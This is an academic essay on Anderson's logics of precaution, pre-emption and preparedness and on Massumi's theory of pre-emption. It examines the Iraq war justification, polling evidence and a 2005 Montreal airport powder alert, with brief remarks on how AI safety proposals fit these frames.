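# Precaution, pre-emption and preparedness: three logics of acting on a future threat, and how AI safety proposals follow them

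## Ben Anderson's three logics of acting on the future

Anticipatory action is action that people take now because of a future event that may never happen. Governments often act this way. They stockpile vaccines against outbreaks that have not begun, build walls against possible floods, and sometimes invade a country because of weapons it might use in the future. Most proposals for making artificial intelligence safe also call for anticipatory action, such as a law, a pause or an emergency plan, because of what a future AI system could do. The academic study of anticipatory action developed around older concerns, chiefly terrorism, disease and the climate, and much of its vocabulary comes from geography and political theory.

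Ben Anderson, a geographer at Durham University in England, supplied a good part of that vocabulary. *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, published in *Progress in Human Geography* in 2010, starts from a puzzle about causes. Causes ordinarily come before their effects, and an attack that nobody has carried out cannot have caused anything, yet a state may send an army in response to one. In Anderson's opening examples, armies had left parts of Iraq and Afghanistan in ruins to pre-empt terrorism, western states had culled birds abroad to prepare for avian flu, and governments were building carbon markets as a precaution against climate change. All of them acted on "what has not and may never happen", a phrase Anderson takes from the philosopher Brian Massumi.

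Anderson resolves the puzzle by arguing that the future is in some sense present. The event has not happened, but people have a graph of it, a story about it or a fear of it, and these things exist now and can lead a cabinet to act. Much of the paper is about how they come to exist and what officials do with them.

### Terrorism, pandemics and climate change

Anderson limited his analysis to North America and western Europe, and mainly to three threats that preoccupied governments there after the attacks of 11 September 2001: terrorism, epidemics that cross between animals and people, and abrupt climate change. He thought officials pictured all three in much the same way. They saw each threat as potentially catastrophic, meaning that it could permanently alter the conditions of life. They saw its source as hard to pick out, because terrorists live among ordinary citizens and viruses travel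 with ordinary poultry and air passengers. They also saw it as already developing somewhere in the present, so a watchful state might catch early warnings.

Anderson concludes that if disaster incubates within normal life, stopping one plot or outbreak does not end the danger, so anticipatory action becomes a permanent part of government. But the open, fast-moving world that breeds these threats also produces the commerce and personal freedom that liberal governments exist to protect, so they cannot just close it down.

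Anderson describes the future in such thinking as both uncertain and indeterminate. A future is uncertain when it goes beyond what anyone now knows, and indeterminate when complete knowledge of it is impossible even in principle. For example, whether a particular state has hidden chemical weapons is uncertain, but inspectors with enough access could find out. Which as-yet-unformed group will someday want such weapons is indeterminate, because no inspection could reveal it.

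### Styles, practices and logics

Anderson analyses anticipatory action in three layers, which he calls styles, practices and logics.

A style is a set of statements about what sort of thing the future is. In the statistician's style, the future resembles the past, so people can estimate the odds of the next flood from a good record of past ones. Anderson thought a newer style had joined it, which he called "premediation", a word he borrowed from Richard Grusin. In this style the future is a surprise, so officials list what is possible, including what is very improbable, and stand ready to add to the list. A style limits which responses can count as sensible. For example, someone who believes the future will break with the past is not reassured that something has never happened before.

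General talk of surprises gives people nothing to act on, however, so they need practices that make a specific future present. Anderson describes calculating, imagining and performing, and his cases show how much these practices differ.

Anderson's example of calculation is a model of infectious disease from Risk Management Solutions, a firm that sells catastrophe models to insurers. The model generates roughly 2,000 possible pandemics, which differ in how infectious and lethal the virus is, where and when it breaks out, and what countermeasures follow. The firm then estimates losses across the set. Insurers get a curve showing the yearly chance of losses above any given level, but no prediction of which pandemic will come.

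Imagination works through pictures and stories. The British government's Foresight directorate commissioned four scenarios of the country's infrastructure under climate change. Each has an artist's impression, a timeline from 2005 to 2055 and short stories about people living in that world. One, "tribal trading", has empty cities and clustered rural communities after a run of extreme weather. The directorate warned readers not to treat any single scenario as a prediction, and spent a year presenting the set at workshops with retail and logistics businesses.

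Performance means acting out the future, as officials did in the 2001 smallpox exercise Dark Winter. *Security and the Future*, a companion paper (Anderson, 2010), describes an exercise by the American research organisation RAND on the aftermath of a nuclear explosion in Long Beach, California. The organisers of these exercises name a generic event, stage its phases from arrival through crisis to recovery, and have participants act out the consequences. Participants feel stress, boredom or shock, and come away with a sense of having lived through the event.

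None of this guarantees that anyone will act. Anderson points to the long debate over apocalyptic images of climate change, which some researchers suspect cause apathy.

For Anderson, a logic is a coherent way of justifying, guiding and carrying out action on a possible future. He prefers the word to "doctrine" or "principle" because those suggest something finished that officials merely apply, whereas he thinks officials reassemble a logic each time they use it. He names other logics besides his three, including deterrence and insurance.

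### Precaution, pre-emption and preparedness

Anderson sums up the three logics in a table. In plainer words, and with a selection of his examples, it runs as follows.

| | Precaution | Pre-emption | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of intervention | After someone has identified the threat, and before the damage becomes irreversible | Before a determinate threat has formed | While the effects of an event are spreading |
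| Kind of uncertainty | A possible future that has a name | A potential event, improbable but severe | A generic event that planners treat as if it will happen |
| Mode of action | Constraining or halting a process from outside | Entering the conditions from which a threat might form, and creating something new there | Building the capacity to respond and recover |
| Examples | Moratoriums on new technologies, climate mitigation | Pre-emptive war, geoengineering | Emergency planning, protection of critical infrastructure |

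Precaution starts from a determinate threat, one specific enough for people to name and investigate even if the science on it remains uncertain. The best-known form of precaution is the precautionary principle of European environmental law. Anyone who acts on it repeatedly faces the question of whether the burden of a measure is proportionate to what the threat could become.

Anderson uses carbon offsets as his example of precaution. A polluter, usually in a rich country, compensates for excess emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere, usually in a poor one. He considers offsets precautionary because governments adopted them after climate change had become a determinate threat but before the point of no return. He also criticizes them for preserving an economy of continual growth. A moratorium is a simpler example of precaution, in which an authority outside the laboratory tells the people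 inside it to stop.

Pre-emption means acting before a threat has taken shape. Anderson relies on the American National Security Strategy of 2002, which promised action against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". Because there is not yet a definite process to halt, the actor has to change the conditions that might produce a threat, which sets new events in motion. Anderson calls this form of action "incitatory". He argues that, by the standard of pre-emption, the new dangers that followed the invasion of Iraq were neither failures nor successes. Those who reason this way have ruled out doing nothing, so they accept unintended effects as a consequence of acting, and some of them find opportunities in the disorder, as private security contractors did in Iraq.

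Anderson's other example of pre-emption is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to offset warming. It fits the table badly, because climate change is his own model of a determinate threat and he concedes in passing that geoengineering comes after the threat has emerged. Going by the row on timing, it belongs under precaution. He evidently classes it as pre-emption because its designers would create something new rather than stop something that already exists.

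Precaution and pre-emption both aim to prevent the bad event. Under preparedness, planners assume the event will happen and try to keep its effects from spreading through the systems people depend on. Anderson's example is Britain's arrangements for civil contingencies after 2004, under which local authorities plan rest centres for evacuees and businesses keep spare communication systems in anonymous industrial units. Planners often speak of resilience, the ability of a system to adapt and recover.

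Anderson is more tentative about the scheme than his table suggests. He offers it as an aid to inquiry, based on how people were using the logics at the time. He doesn't tie any logic to a particular actor or target, and he says several can coexist in the response to one threat. For example, his table lists new counterterrorism laws under precaution and war against terrorists and their supposed suppliers under pre-emption.

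Identifying the logic a measure follows also does not settle whether the measure is a bad one. Anderson warns critics against "facile denunciation" of any action that looks to the future, and he dismisses the complaint that such action robs the future of its openness. Some lives do need protecting. He asks which lives a measure protects, which it abandons or destroys, who decides, and with what effects. A carbon offset, a war and an evacuation centre distribute safety very differently, and knowing the logic of each is not enough to tell how.

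### Four questions for sorting a measure

Anderson's table yields three questions that anyone can put to a proposal, whatever its subject. A fourth is worth adding.

1. When does the measure act: before a threat has formed, after someone has identified it, or after the event?
2. How definite is the threat?
3. Does the measure halt something, create something, or repair something?
4. What finding would end it?

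The fourth question comes from Massumi's work on the American war on terror, not from Anderson. Massumi's 2005 conference paper, *The Future Birth of the Affective Fact*, argued that the Bush administration had found a way of making decisions that ruled out error, so that its decisions "have always already been right". If a government acts because it felt threatened, later finding that there was no danger does not undermine its reason for acting. The question is useful whether or not Massumi's account is true of the Bush administration, because some measures come with a stated condition for withdrawing them and others do not.

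A government can lift a moratorium on a new chemical when trials show the chemical to be harmless. No such finding would end the need for a fire brigade, but this is acceptable because fires keep happening and the brigade does little harm between them. No finding can undo a single irreversible act, so asking what would end it is of no use once it is over. The lack of a finding that would end a measure is therefore a worry mainly where the measure itself does continuing or permanent damage.

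Applying the questions to AI safety proposals goes beyond what either author did. Anderson's paper does not discuss AI. Massumi (2025), in *Preemption Today*, counts AI machine learning systems among the spheres in which the logic of pre-emption now operates, along with drone warfare and Chinese policing of crimes not yet committed. His claim is about what such systems do, not about proposals to restrain or secure them.

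### Whether precaution and pre-emption come apart

Some scholars question whether precaution and pre-emption are distinct. De Goede and Randalls (2009), in *Precaution, preemption*, compared the politics of terrorism and climate change and found that people call for action on both in much the same way. They describe a total threat, picture it through catastrophic visions, and plead for early action. De Goede and Randalls trace a joint history in which the two ideas are "not easily separable", and they worry that both kinds of plea shut down debate. Diprose, Stephenson and colleagues (2008), in *Governing the future*, went further and described the features common to precaution, pre-emption and preparedness as a single "paradigm of prudence".

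In the study of risk, Stern and Wiener (2006) made a more detailed case for overlap. *Precaution Against Terrorism* argued that the Bush doctrine was the precautionary principle applied to terrorists and hostile states. It compared President Bush's statement in 2002 that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long" with a remark that year by Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, that nobody who smells smoke waits for the house to burn down. The parallel extends to the burden of proof. Strong versions of the precautionary principle require a manufacturer to show that a product is safe, and in 2003 the American and British governments held that Iraq had to show it had no weapons of mass destruction. Critics of the two policies also made similar demands, though from opposite political sides. Joschka Fischer, a Green and then Germany's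 foreign minister, demanded new facts and a threat assessment before any war, as industry lobbyists do before any regulation.

Stern and Wiener treat precaution as a matter of degree. A measure is more precautionary the earlier it comes and the more stringent it is. On this scale, a pesticide ban and an unprovoked invasion are both precautionary, with the invasion at the far end.

Anderson's paper does not cite de Goede and Randalls, but it contains an answer to them. He accepts nearly all of their position. Precaution and pre-emption both involve action under uncertainty, depend on collective apprehension, and abandon estimating risk from the frequency of past events. But he insists that they intervene differently. A precautionary measure acts from outside to stop or constrain a process that exists, or could exist, without it, while a pre-emptive measure works by starting a process.

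The answer is fair, because the paired quotations show that Bush and Wallström gave the same reason for acting early, not that they proposed the same kind of act. Still, Anderson's distinction is less sharp than he makes it sound. Carbon offsets, his leading case of precaution, created a new commodity and a global market. If creating things were enough to make a measure pre-emptive, offsets would qualify. The distinction holds only if it concerns how a measure is supposed to succeed. An offset succeeds if emissions fall, and the market is a means to that end. A moratorium can succeed without creating anything new, but a war to remake a hostile region cannot, because remaking the region is how it is supposed to remove the threat.

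On this reading, the third of the four questions, about the mode of action, is the most useful for classifying a measure. Timing and definiteness are matters of degree, as Stern and Wiener saw, so two careful people could place the same measure differently on either. When the questions give conflicting answers, the mode of action should decide. Anderson must have reasoned the same way about geoengineering.

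Precaution and pre-emption also overlap on the fourth question, because precautionary measures can lack an end condition just as pre-emptive ones can. Stern and Wiener point out that it is hard to prove a negative. If Saddam Hussein had disclosed some forbidden material, he would have raised suspicion that he was hiding more, and when he disclosed none, his accusers could call it stonewalling. A regulator who demands proof of safety without ever saying what would count as proof puts a manufacturer in the same position. Stern and Wiener report an objection from Olivier Godard, that the more careful versions of the precautionary principle require proportion, cost-benefit analysis and provisional measures, and that the Iraq war met none of these tests. Stern and Wiener answered that the war matched the aggressive versions, which lack such requirements. Both points seem right, so only some of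 the measures called "precaution" can be revised by those who impose them.

### Three confusions of wording

Pre-emption has an unrelated meaning in American law, where it refers to federal law displacing state law on the same subject. News about AI policy in the United States mostly uses the word in this sense, in coverage of disputes over whether Congress should override state AI laws.

Humanitarian agencies use "anticipatory action" more narrowly, to mean money that donors agree on beforehand and release when a drought or flood forecast, for example, crosses a set threshold. In Anderson's terms this is closest to preparedness, since the agency expects the disaster to happen and pays to reduce its effects.

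The most troublesome confusion is probably over how these terms are used about war. Stern and Wiener explain that strategists and lawyers call a war preemptive when a state strikes first against an imminent attack, and preventive when no attack is imminent. International law has traditionally tolerated preemptive war and is far less accepting of preventive war. The legal usage is still current. In 2026 Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, defended the attack on Iran by arguing that Israel was about to strike, that Iran would respond against American bases, and that the threat was therefore imminent. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* treats his argument as a claim of preemptive, or anticipatory, self-defence.

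Massumi uses these terms in nearly the opposite way from strategists. He calls action against a threat that has not taken definite form "pre-emption", while strategists would call it preventive war. He reserves "prevention" for removing known causes that people can assess empirically, as Philipp Kender puts it in *Ontopower by Brian Massumi*, a Society and Space review of Massumi's later book. The Bush administration added to the confusion in 2002 by announcing that it would "act preemptively" while describing what strategists call preventive war.

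## The invasion of Iraq and Brian Massumi's theory of pre-emption

Massumi built his theory of pre-emption on the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The Bush administration had argued for the war mainly by claiming that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. When it became clear that he had none, President Bush maintained that the invasion had still been right, and he won re-election in November 2004. Massumi wanted to know how a justification could survive after its factual claims proved false.

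### The rule that Bush changed

The older rule allowed a first strike only against an imminent attack, and lawyers usually looked for a visible sign of one, such as an enemy mobilizing its army, navy or air force. The White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us*, a chapter of the National Security Strategy of September 2002, restated this rule and then called for adapting it. It argued that terrorists and "rogue states" did not plan to attack by conventional means. A government that waited for a mobilization might therefore never see one.

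The administration's new rule went much further than the old one. Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* noted that the rule threatened hostile states even if no one could link them to global terrorism. The paper also quoted the administration's claim that there was a case for acting "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War*, every American president had reserved the right to pre-empt an urgent threat. Bush added a right to disarm an enemy whose weapons might endanger the country later.

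Official explanations blurred the difference. An American military news article, DVIDS's *U.S. National Security Strategy Based on American Values*, defined pre-emption as attacking a threat before it materializes, and gave Israel's first strike in 1967 as a classic case. But it also described the Egyptian army as poised to attack, which means the threat had already materialized and the old rule covered it.

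Bush had given his reasons that June in his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (2002). He said that deterrence means nothing to terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend, and that containment fails when a dictator can put his weapons on missiles or secretly hand them to terrorists. He accepted that both strategies still worked in some cases, but wanted the United States to confront the worst threats "before they emerge".

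Iraq did not fit this reasoning well. Saddam had a country to lose, so the argument about stateless networks did not apply to him. The reasoning in the speech applies to a ruler like him mainly because he might secretly give weapons to terrorists. The case for invading Iraq therefore needed two factual claims, that Saddam had the weapons and that he had terrorist allies. Massumi traces what happened to each claim.

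### Prevention, deterrence and pre-emption

Massumi compares three ways of dealing with a threat, which differ in what they assume people can know and in how they produce their effects. Gross (2021) follows the comparison closely in *Ontopouvoir*, a French review of Massumi's book *Ontopower* (2015).

Prevention means removing the known causes of a threat, and it assumes that people can measure the threat. Massumi's example is social conflict. Someone who thinks poverty causes conflict can measure poverty with economic and health statistics and then try to reduce it. Causation here runs in the usual direction, from past to future, and removing the cause should remove the effect.

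Deterrence takes over when a danger is too close for anyone to work on its causes. It also assumes that people can assess the threat, as each side in the Cold War could by estimating the other's missiles. Fear of a nuclear attack leads a state to build weapons that would annihilate the attacker, the opponent does the same, and the prospect of mutual destruction restrains both. An event that has not happened therefore drives what both states do, which Massumi describes as a future effect becoming a present cause. He thinks deterrence works only between opponents of roughly equal strength who share at least some good sense and concern for human survival.

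Pre-emption begins when prevention has failed and the conditions for deterrence are missing. The threat has not taken shape, so more investigation would not settle what it is. A future event drives pre-emption, as it does deterrence, but pre-emption does not produce a balance. The actor goes on the offensive and provokes the threat into taking a form the actor can fight. In his 2005 paper, Massumi wrote, "Preemption does not prevent, it effects". Gross adds that on this account the state comes to resemble its enemy, because it responds to attackers who could appear anywhere by giving its own forces the same ability, including at home.

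Massumi calls pre-emption an "operative logic", which *Prevention, Deterrence, Preemption* (Massumi, 2017) describes as both an epistemology and an ontology with a tendency to propel itself. An operative logic is a pattern of action that comes with ideas about what the world contains (the ontology) and what people can know about it (the epistemology), and that tends to create the conditions for more action of the same kind. In the nuclear arms race, for example, each side built missiles in response to the other's and so gave the other a reason to build more. The race could therefore continue even if no leader on either side wanted it to. Massumi believes that pre-emption came to define its period as deterrence had defined the Cold War.

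Massumi therefore means more by "logic" than Anderson does. Anderson describes officials putting a logic together anew each time they use it, whereas Massumi treats it as a process with its own momentum, which is a much larger claim to prove.

### The double conditional

The best-known part of the theory concerns how the case for the war changed when the weapons were not found. *Przyszłe narodziny afektywnego faktu* (Massumi, 2019), the Polish version of a chapter of *Ontopower*, describes how Bush, campaigning for re-election in July 2004, conceded that nobody had found stockpiles of weapons. He still believed the invasion was right, because it had removed a declared enemy who had been capable of producing such weapons and could have passed them to terrorists.

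Massumi reads this as one stage in a retreat. The administration first claimed that Saddam had the weapons, then fell back to claiming that he could make them. Its third position was that he might have lacked the capacity but would have used it if he had had it. Different evidence bears on each of these claims. Massumi calls the third the double conditional, because it joins a "could have" to a "would have".

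| Claim | What could refute it | What investigators reported after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam has the weapons | A thorough search of the country | They found no stockpiles |
| He could make them | Inspection of laboratories, factories, staff and supplies | Iraq's capability had essentially gone by 1991 |
| He would have made them if he could | No search or inspection | He hoped to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended |

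The right-hand column gives the main conclusions of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for the weapons and reported in the autumn of 2004.

No search could disprove the third claim. Finding no weapons or laboratories proves that Saddam lacked the means, which the claim's supporters already accept. His restraint proves nothing either, because he had no opportunity to do otherwise. The passage of time doesn't disprove the claim, since he might have acquired the means in any later year. Massumi says that the claim rests on an assumption about character and intention, which facts cannot make certain, yet its supporters state it with complete conviction. He attributes their conviction to feeling, and notes that Bush was proud of deciding by instinct.

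That is a little too strong, because people do find evidence about intentions, and courts rely on it every day. Such evidence can make the third claim more or less probable, though it can't refute it. The survey group interviewed Saddam's aides and got some idea of what he wanted, which lent the claim some support. But even if the claim is true, it is a poor reason for invading Iraq, because many hostile governments would probably build terrible weapons if they had the chance, and the same reason would justify invading all of them.

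It is also unclear how far Bush retreated. In the 2004 statement he said that Saddam *had* the capability, which is the second claim, and the survey group contradicted it within months. Massumi notices this, and to reach the third claim he turns to Gary Dorrien's history of the neoconservatives. Dorrien reported that the Pentagon's neoconservatives thought the CIA focused too much on what Saddam could do and too little on what he would do if he could. The double conditional may well have circulated in Washington, but there is less evidence that Bush made this argument himself.

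The retreat also complicates Iraq's place in Massumi's theory, in which pre-emption responds to a threat that has not taken definite form. The claim that Iraq possessed chemical weapons was definite, and inspectors could check it. The threat became indefinite only as the war's advocates retreated from their original claims. So Iraq better illustrates how people defend a pre-emptive act afterwards than how they decide on one.

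### How the invasion brought al-Qaeda into the argument

The administration's second factual claim before the war was that Saddam was connected with al-Qaeda. By Massumi's account, it had to withdraw this claim well before the summer of 2005. By that summer, however, al-Qaeda really was in Iraq. In a radio address that June, Bush acknowledged that some people disagreed with his decision to remove Saddam, but said everyone could agree that terrorists had made Iraq a central front in the war on terror.

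Massumi thinks this turned a failed prediction into a successful one. On this reasoning, al-Qaeda's presence in Iraq showed that it would have come earlier if it could, so the threat must have existed all along. Bush did not mention the obvious alternative, that the invasion had brought the terrorists in. Massumi concludes that the reasoning can be applied whether or not a threat appears. If the threat never appears, it would have appeared given the chance, and if it does appear, it was always latent.

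The history mostly supports Massumi on this point, though it is more complicated than he suggests. The war helped create the al-Qaeda base in Iraq that it was meant to prevent. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the Jordanian militant who led al-Qaeda in Iraq, had spent time in the country before the invasion. But he swore allegiance to Osama bin Laden only in October 2004, and his organization grew by fighting the occupation.

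Massumi's most important general claim, which he draws from this, is that pre-emption can produce what it was meant to stop without weakening its own justification. The unwanted result even strengthens the case for continuing, which is what he means by calling the logic self-propelling.

Massumi's reading of the radio address is less convincing. Bush was explaining why he would not withdraw the troops. He accepted that people could disagree about the original decision to invade, and argued from the situation in 2005. A reason to continue a war does not necessarily justify having started it, and Bush did not use al-Qaeda's arrival to vindicate the invasion, at least in the words Massumi quotes. The address does support Massumi's point about momentum, because it shows that the war had created a reason to continue it.

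The two effects call for different responses from a critic. If an action creates new reasons to continue, a critic can accept that the present danger is real and ask whether more of the same action will reduce it. If officials treat the new danger as proof that they were right to act, the critic has to examine what they knew when they first acted. Massumi does not separate the two effects, which makes pre-emption look harder to argue against than it is.

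### Whether the missing weapons mattered to voters

Massumi believes that threats work politically by being felt, which implies that facts alone should do little to weaken support for a war. He writes that polls first showed a majority of Americans against the Iraq war in the summer of 2005. In his account, support began to fall long after everyone knew that the factual case had collapsed, and it fell because of the photographs of American soldiers torturing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which became public in April 2004. The missing weapons started to matter to voters only then, he argues, because the images had offset the force of the original fear.

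Massumi's own dates are a problem for his claim that the photographs produced the majority. They appeared more than a year before it, and Bush won an election in between. They also came before the July 2004 statement that Massumi presents as Bush's first admission that the weapons were missing.

Polls from the period don't fit the claim either. Gallup repeatedly asked Americans whether sending troops to Iraq had been a mistake. About 23 percent said yes in March 2003, just after the invasion, and around 40 percent did by that October. The figure was 42 percent in mid-April 2004, shortly before the photographs came out, and 44 percent in early May, shortly after. It reached 54 percent in late June, a year before the first majority Massumi cites, and then fluctuated around 50 percent.

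So a large part of the decline came before the photographs came out, while the search was finding nothing. One drop seems to follow the news about weapons fairly closely. David Kay, who had led the search, told the Senate at the end of January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who thought the war was the right decision fell from about 65 percent in January to about 56 percent in February.

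National polls can't show whether the missing weapons mattered more than anything else. American soldiers were dying throughout, and April 2004, the month the photographs were published, was also the deadliest month for them up to then. But the polls are evidence against the view that facts had little effect until an image gave them force, because many people seem to have heard that there were no weapons and changed their minds.

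Massumi's argument about the election is stronger. A majority of voters chose Bush even after Kay had testified, the photographs had appeared and the survey group had reported. The justification could survive without persuading everyone, as long as it was good enough for his supporters.

### Pretext or logic

Kender (2016), in his review *Ontopower. War, Powers, and the State of Perception*, asks a more basic question: whether Massumi, by taking the administration's talk of pre-emption at face value, has treated a convenient excuse for aggression as the governing logic of an age. If Bush and his advisers wanted the war for other reasons and needed a justification, we would expect their arguments to shift as they did.

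Some of Massumi's own evidence supports this. His 2005 paper cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that Bush never debated the merits of invading with his war cabinet, and who saw signs that he had decided as early as November 2001. It also cites the Downing Street memo, a British record suggesting that by the summer of 2002 Washington was fitting the facts to the policy. Massumi takes this to show a new kind of decision, one that seems to precede its own making. But the same evidence could have a simpler explanation, that Bush had made up his mind and was looking for reasons. Massumi dismisses the charge of deception as "facile" but does not show that it is false.

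One way to test whether pre-emption was a logic or just a pretext for invading Iraq is to look for the same reasoning where nobody needed an excuse to invade. Stockdale (2016) argues in *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security* that security agencies came to act because of uncertainty rather than in spite of it, and that this continued under President Obama. He reports that American officials told a court in 2015 that they put people on no-fly lists by making "predictive judgements" about what they might do. A former CIA analyst testified that there was no sign the government had assessed whether such judgements were scientifically valid.

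Stockdale's other example is Mohamed Hersi, whom Canadian police arrested at Toronto airport in 2011 on suspicion of planning to join the militant group al-Shabaab in Somalia. The police said their investigation had not indicated that he was a direct threat to Canada or Canadians. A court still convicted him of attempting to participate in terrorist activity and gave him the maximum sentence of ten years. His lawyer called it close to a thought crime. Stockdale argues more generally that someone suspected of a future act can never prove his innocence, because the act has not happened and there can be no evidence about it.

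These cases make the pretext theory look incomplete, since the habit of acting on imagined futures evidently outlasted the people who argued for the Iraq war. But they do not establish an operative logic that defines an epoch. As Stockdale concedes, the law of conspiracy has long allowed arrests before a crime takes place, and Hersi had a trial at which his lawyers could contest the evidence. The watchlists are the better example, but even there officials could have checked their predictions against what people later did.

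The two explanations can both be true. A government may adopt an argument cynically, and its agencies may then come to depend on it for their budgets, laws and careers. Phil Reynolds, who reviewed *Ontopower* for the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, read the book as a practical warning that a nation might convince itself of a threat "that isn't really there" and start a war. This could happen whether or not the first person to describe the threat was sincere.

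But defending Massumi in this way makes it difficult to say what would count against his theory. If the logic operates whether or not anyone believes in it, then sincere statements, cynical statements and silence are all compatible with it. Massumi makes the same complaint about the war.

Kender's other criticism is that Massumi departs from Michel Foucault, the French philosopher whose account of power he claims to extend. Foucault saw power as a relation between people who are free to respond to one another, and thought a study of power should start with these relations and work up to larger mechanisms. Kender objects that Massumi starts at the top in *Ontopower*, where only state security agencies and the capitalist economy exercise power, and that he never discusses Foucault's definition. Kender also thinks this view makes resistance nearly pointless, since anyone who defeated the present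 power would only take its place.

Massumi's account does have a basis in Foucault's work. Massumi (2009) begins from a passage in which Foucault describes a form of government that changes variables in the environment instead of shaping individuals directly. Pre-emption fits that description reasonably well, since it tries to change the conditions from which threats arise. Massumi also has a partial answer about resistance. In an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Histories of Violence*, he treats the power to change as basic and domination as something that must be constantly maintained and so can fail. This theory of power differs from Foucault's in some respects. Kender is probably right that Massumi departs from Foucault, but the double conditional can still be a good description of an argument.

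### A bad justification and a wrong act

Showing that a justification is unfalsifiable does not show that the action was wrong. An unfalsifiable justification gives an action no support, because its defenders would offer it however things turned out, but the action may have other support. Some people backed the invasion of Iraq because Saddam was a murderous dictator, and that argument can be checked against evidence about his prisons and mass graves. Massumi's analysis does not address whether it was enough to justify the war.

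A government can also start a disastrous war for a testable reason, particularly if it does not wait for the test. The original claim about Iraq's weapons was falsifiable, and it turned out to be false. United Nations inspectors were working in Iraq in the months before the invasion.

It can sometimes be reasonable to say that one was right to act even though the danger turned out not to exist. A family that smells gas and leaves the house has acted sensibly even if an engineer finds no leak. This defence is respectable because other people can check it by asking how strong the smell was, how much disruption leaving caused and whether anyone could have called the engineer first. Bush's defence could have met the same standard if he had relied on what the intelligence reasonably showed in March 2003, because critics could examine that intelligence, and many did. The double conditional prevents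 this kind of checking because it moves the argument from what people knew to what an enemy would have done in circumstances that never arose.

The fairly modest lesson of Massumi's analysis is therefore that it helps to notice when someone replaces the original claim about the threat with a weaker one, as well as to ask what finding would end a measure.

### "Preemption Today"

In the abstract of *Preemption Today* (2025), Massumi observes that presidents after Bush stopped naming pre-emption in official statements of American security policy, while NATO began to name it explicitly in its strategy. He argues that the logic continued without the name in American military practice and also spread into domestic life. His examples include drone warfare, Chinese policing of "pre-crime", machine learning, talk about safety in North America, and the conspiracy thinking of Donald Trump's MAGA movement.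 He holds that each recast the formula in its own way.

Machine learning might fit this logic too. Suppose a police force uses a model to score people by how likely they are to commit a violent crime, and detains everyone with a high score. None of the detainees commits a crime that month. The police can call this a success, but the result would have been the same if the model had chosen names at random, because detainees have few opportunities to attack anyone. In place of evidence, the police can use the double conditional that the detainees would have committed crimes if they could have. They could still test the model on past cases with known outcomes, much as the American government could have tested its watchlists.

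In this example, AI is a tool of pre-emption and the threat is a human being. People who warn about dangerous AI have the reverse case in mind, where AI is the threat and human institutions act against it. A law forbidding the police to detain people on the basis of a model's score would restrict the use of AI in order to limit pre-emption.

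## The Montreal airport alert and threat as an "affective fact"

Massumi thought that pre-emption had also entered civil life, even in countries not at war. His main example is an alert at Montreal's airport in early May 2005, when white powder spilled from a suitcase. The powder might have been anthrax, a bacterium that had killed five Americans in 2001 after someone sent it through the post, and only a laboratory test could confirm it. In Massumi's telling, the authorities closed the airport and the motorway leading to it. Crews arrived in white protective suits, frightened passengers waited inside the terminal, and a news helicopter circled.

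The powder turned out to be flour. Massumi wrote in a 2005 draft that it was identified a day later, but he changed this to two weeks in the version published as a chapter of *Ontopower*. Two weeks is the better figure to use because the chapter is the later and more considered text. Massumi writes that reports kept calling the incident a "toxic substance alert" and that nobody called it a "flour alert".

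He uses the incident to explain what he calls an "affective fact", a threat that has the political effects of a fact because people felt it, whether or not the danger existed.

### How an alarm works

The 2005 draft condenses the mechanism into three short sentences: "Threat triggers fear. The fear is of disruption. The fear is a disruption."

The airport alert began with the powder, which officials took as a sign of danger. Massumi describes this kind of sign with a term from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, the "index", which is a sign with a real connection to what it indicates, as smoke has to fire. Smoke is ordinarily evidence of a fire that has already started, but the powder pointed to an attack that had not happened and might never happen. Officials had to respond before they knew what the powder was.

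From their alarm, everyone then learned which danger to fear. While the alert lasted, the powder officially counted as toxic because it was a white powder, and everyone from the police to the press acted accordingly. In Massumi's account, the measures against an anthrax attack emptied the terminal, stopped the traffic and frightened the city, much as an attack would have. He concludes that defensive pre-emption, like the invasion of Iraq, can produce what it was meant to prevent.

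Finally, officials named the alert before anyone knew the facts, and the name stuck. Massumi expected that after enough repetition people would conclude that there really had been anthrax at the airport. He thinks repetition also convinced people that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A Harris poll gives this some support. In July 2006, almost two years after the official search had reported none, half of American adults still believed that Iraq had possessed such weapons when the war began.

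Massumi adds that people count an alarm as correct if the response is fast and fits the threat as described, even if no such threat exists. He infers this from a case in New York. In October 2005 the mayor, Michael Bloomberg, warned of a very specific threat to bomb the subway and buses at nineteen places at once. Police searched passengers, and a suspicious bottle at Penn Station was seized and destroyed. The next day the Department of Homeland Security expressed serious doubts about the threat, and the police commissioner answered that it had been so specific that the city had to act.

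An alarm of this kind has no obvious stopping point. In *Fear (The spectrum said)*, an essay on the American government's colour-coded terror alerts, Massumi observed that the country had moved between yellow and orange since the alerts were introduced in March 2002. The government scrapped the scale in 2011 without ever lowering the national level to blue or green.

### What the news reports described

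A Canadian Press report from the time, *Four People Treated After Unknown Substance Leaks at Montreal Airport* (2005), describes a much smaller event, almost certainly the same one. In its account, the powder was in a package about the size of a ring box that came from London on a British Airways flight. A customs employee opened it and felt ill. Four people complained of sore throats, headaches and difficulty breathing, and firefighters in gas masks hosed them down outside in the cold. But the police sealed off only the immediate area. The rest of the airport kept working, and no flights were cancelled or delayed.

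Massumi may have relied on local coverage that described wider closures. If the Canadian Press report is right, though, the response came to resemble an attack, as he describes, only for the eleven people in the customs area. The order of events also differs from his account, because someone fell ill before the emergency crews came, so they had more evidence than the colour of a powder. An ambulance spokesman did suggest that stress might explain why a man with a heart condition had to go to hospital. That fits Massumi's account, since fear would have hurt the man even though the powder was harmless.

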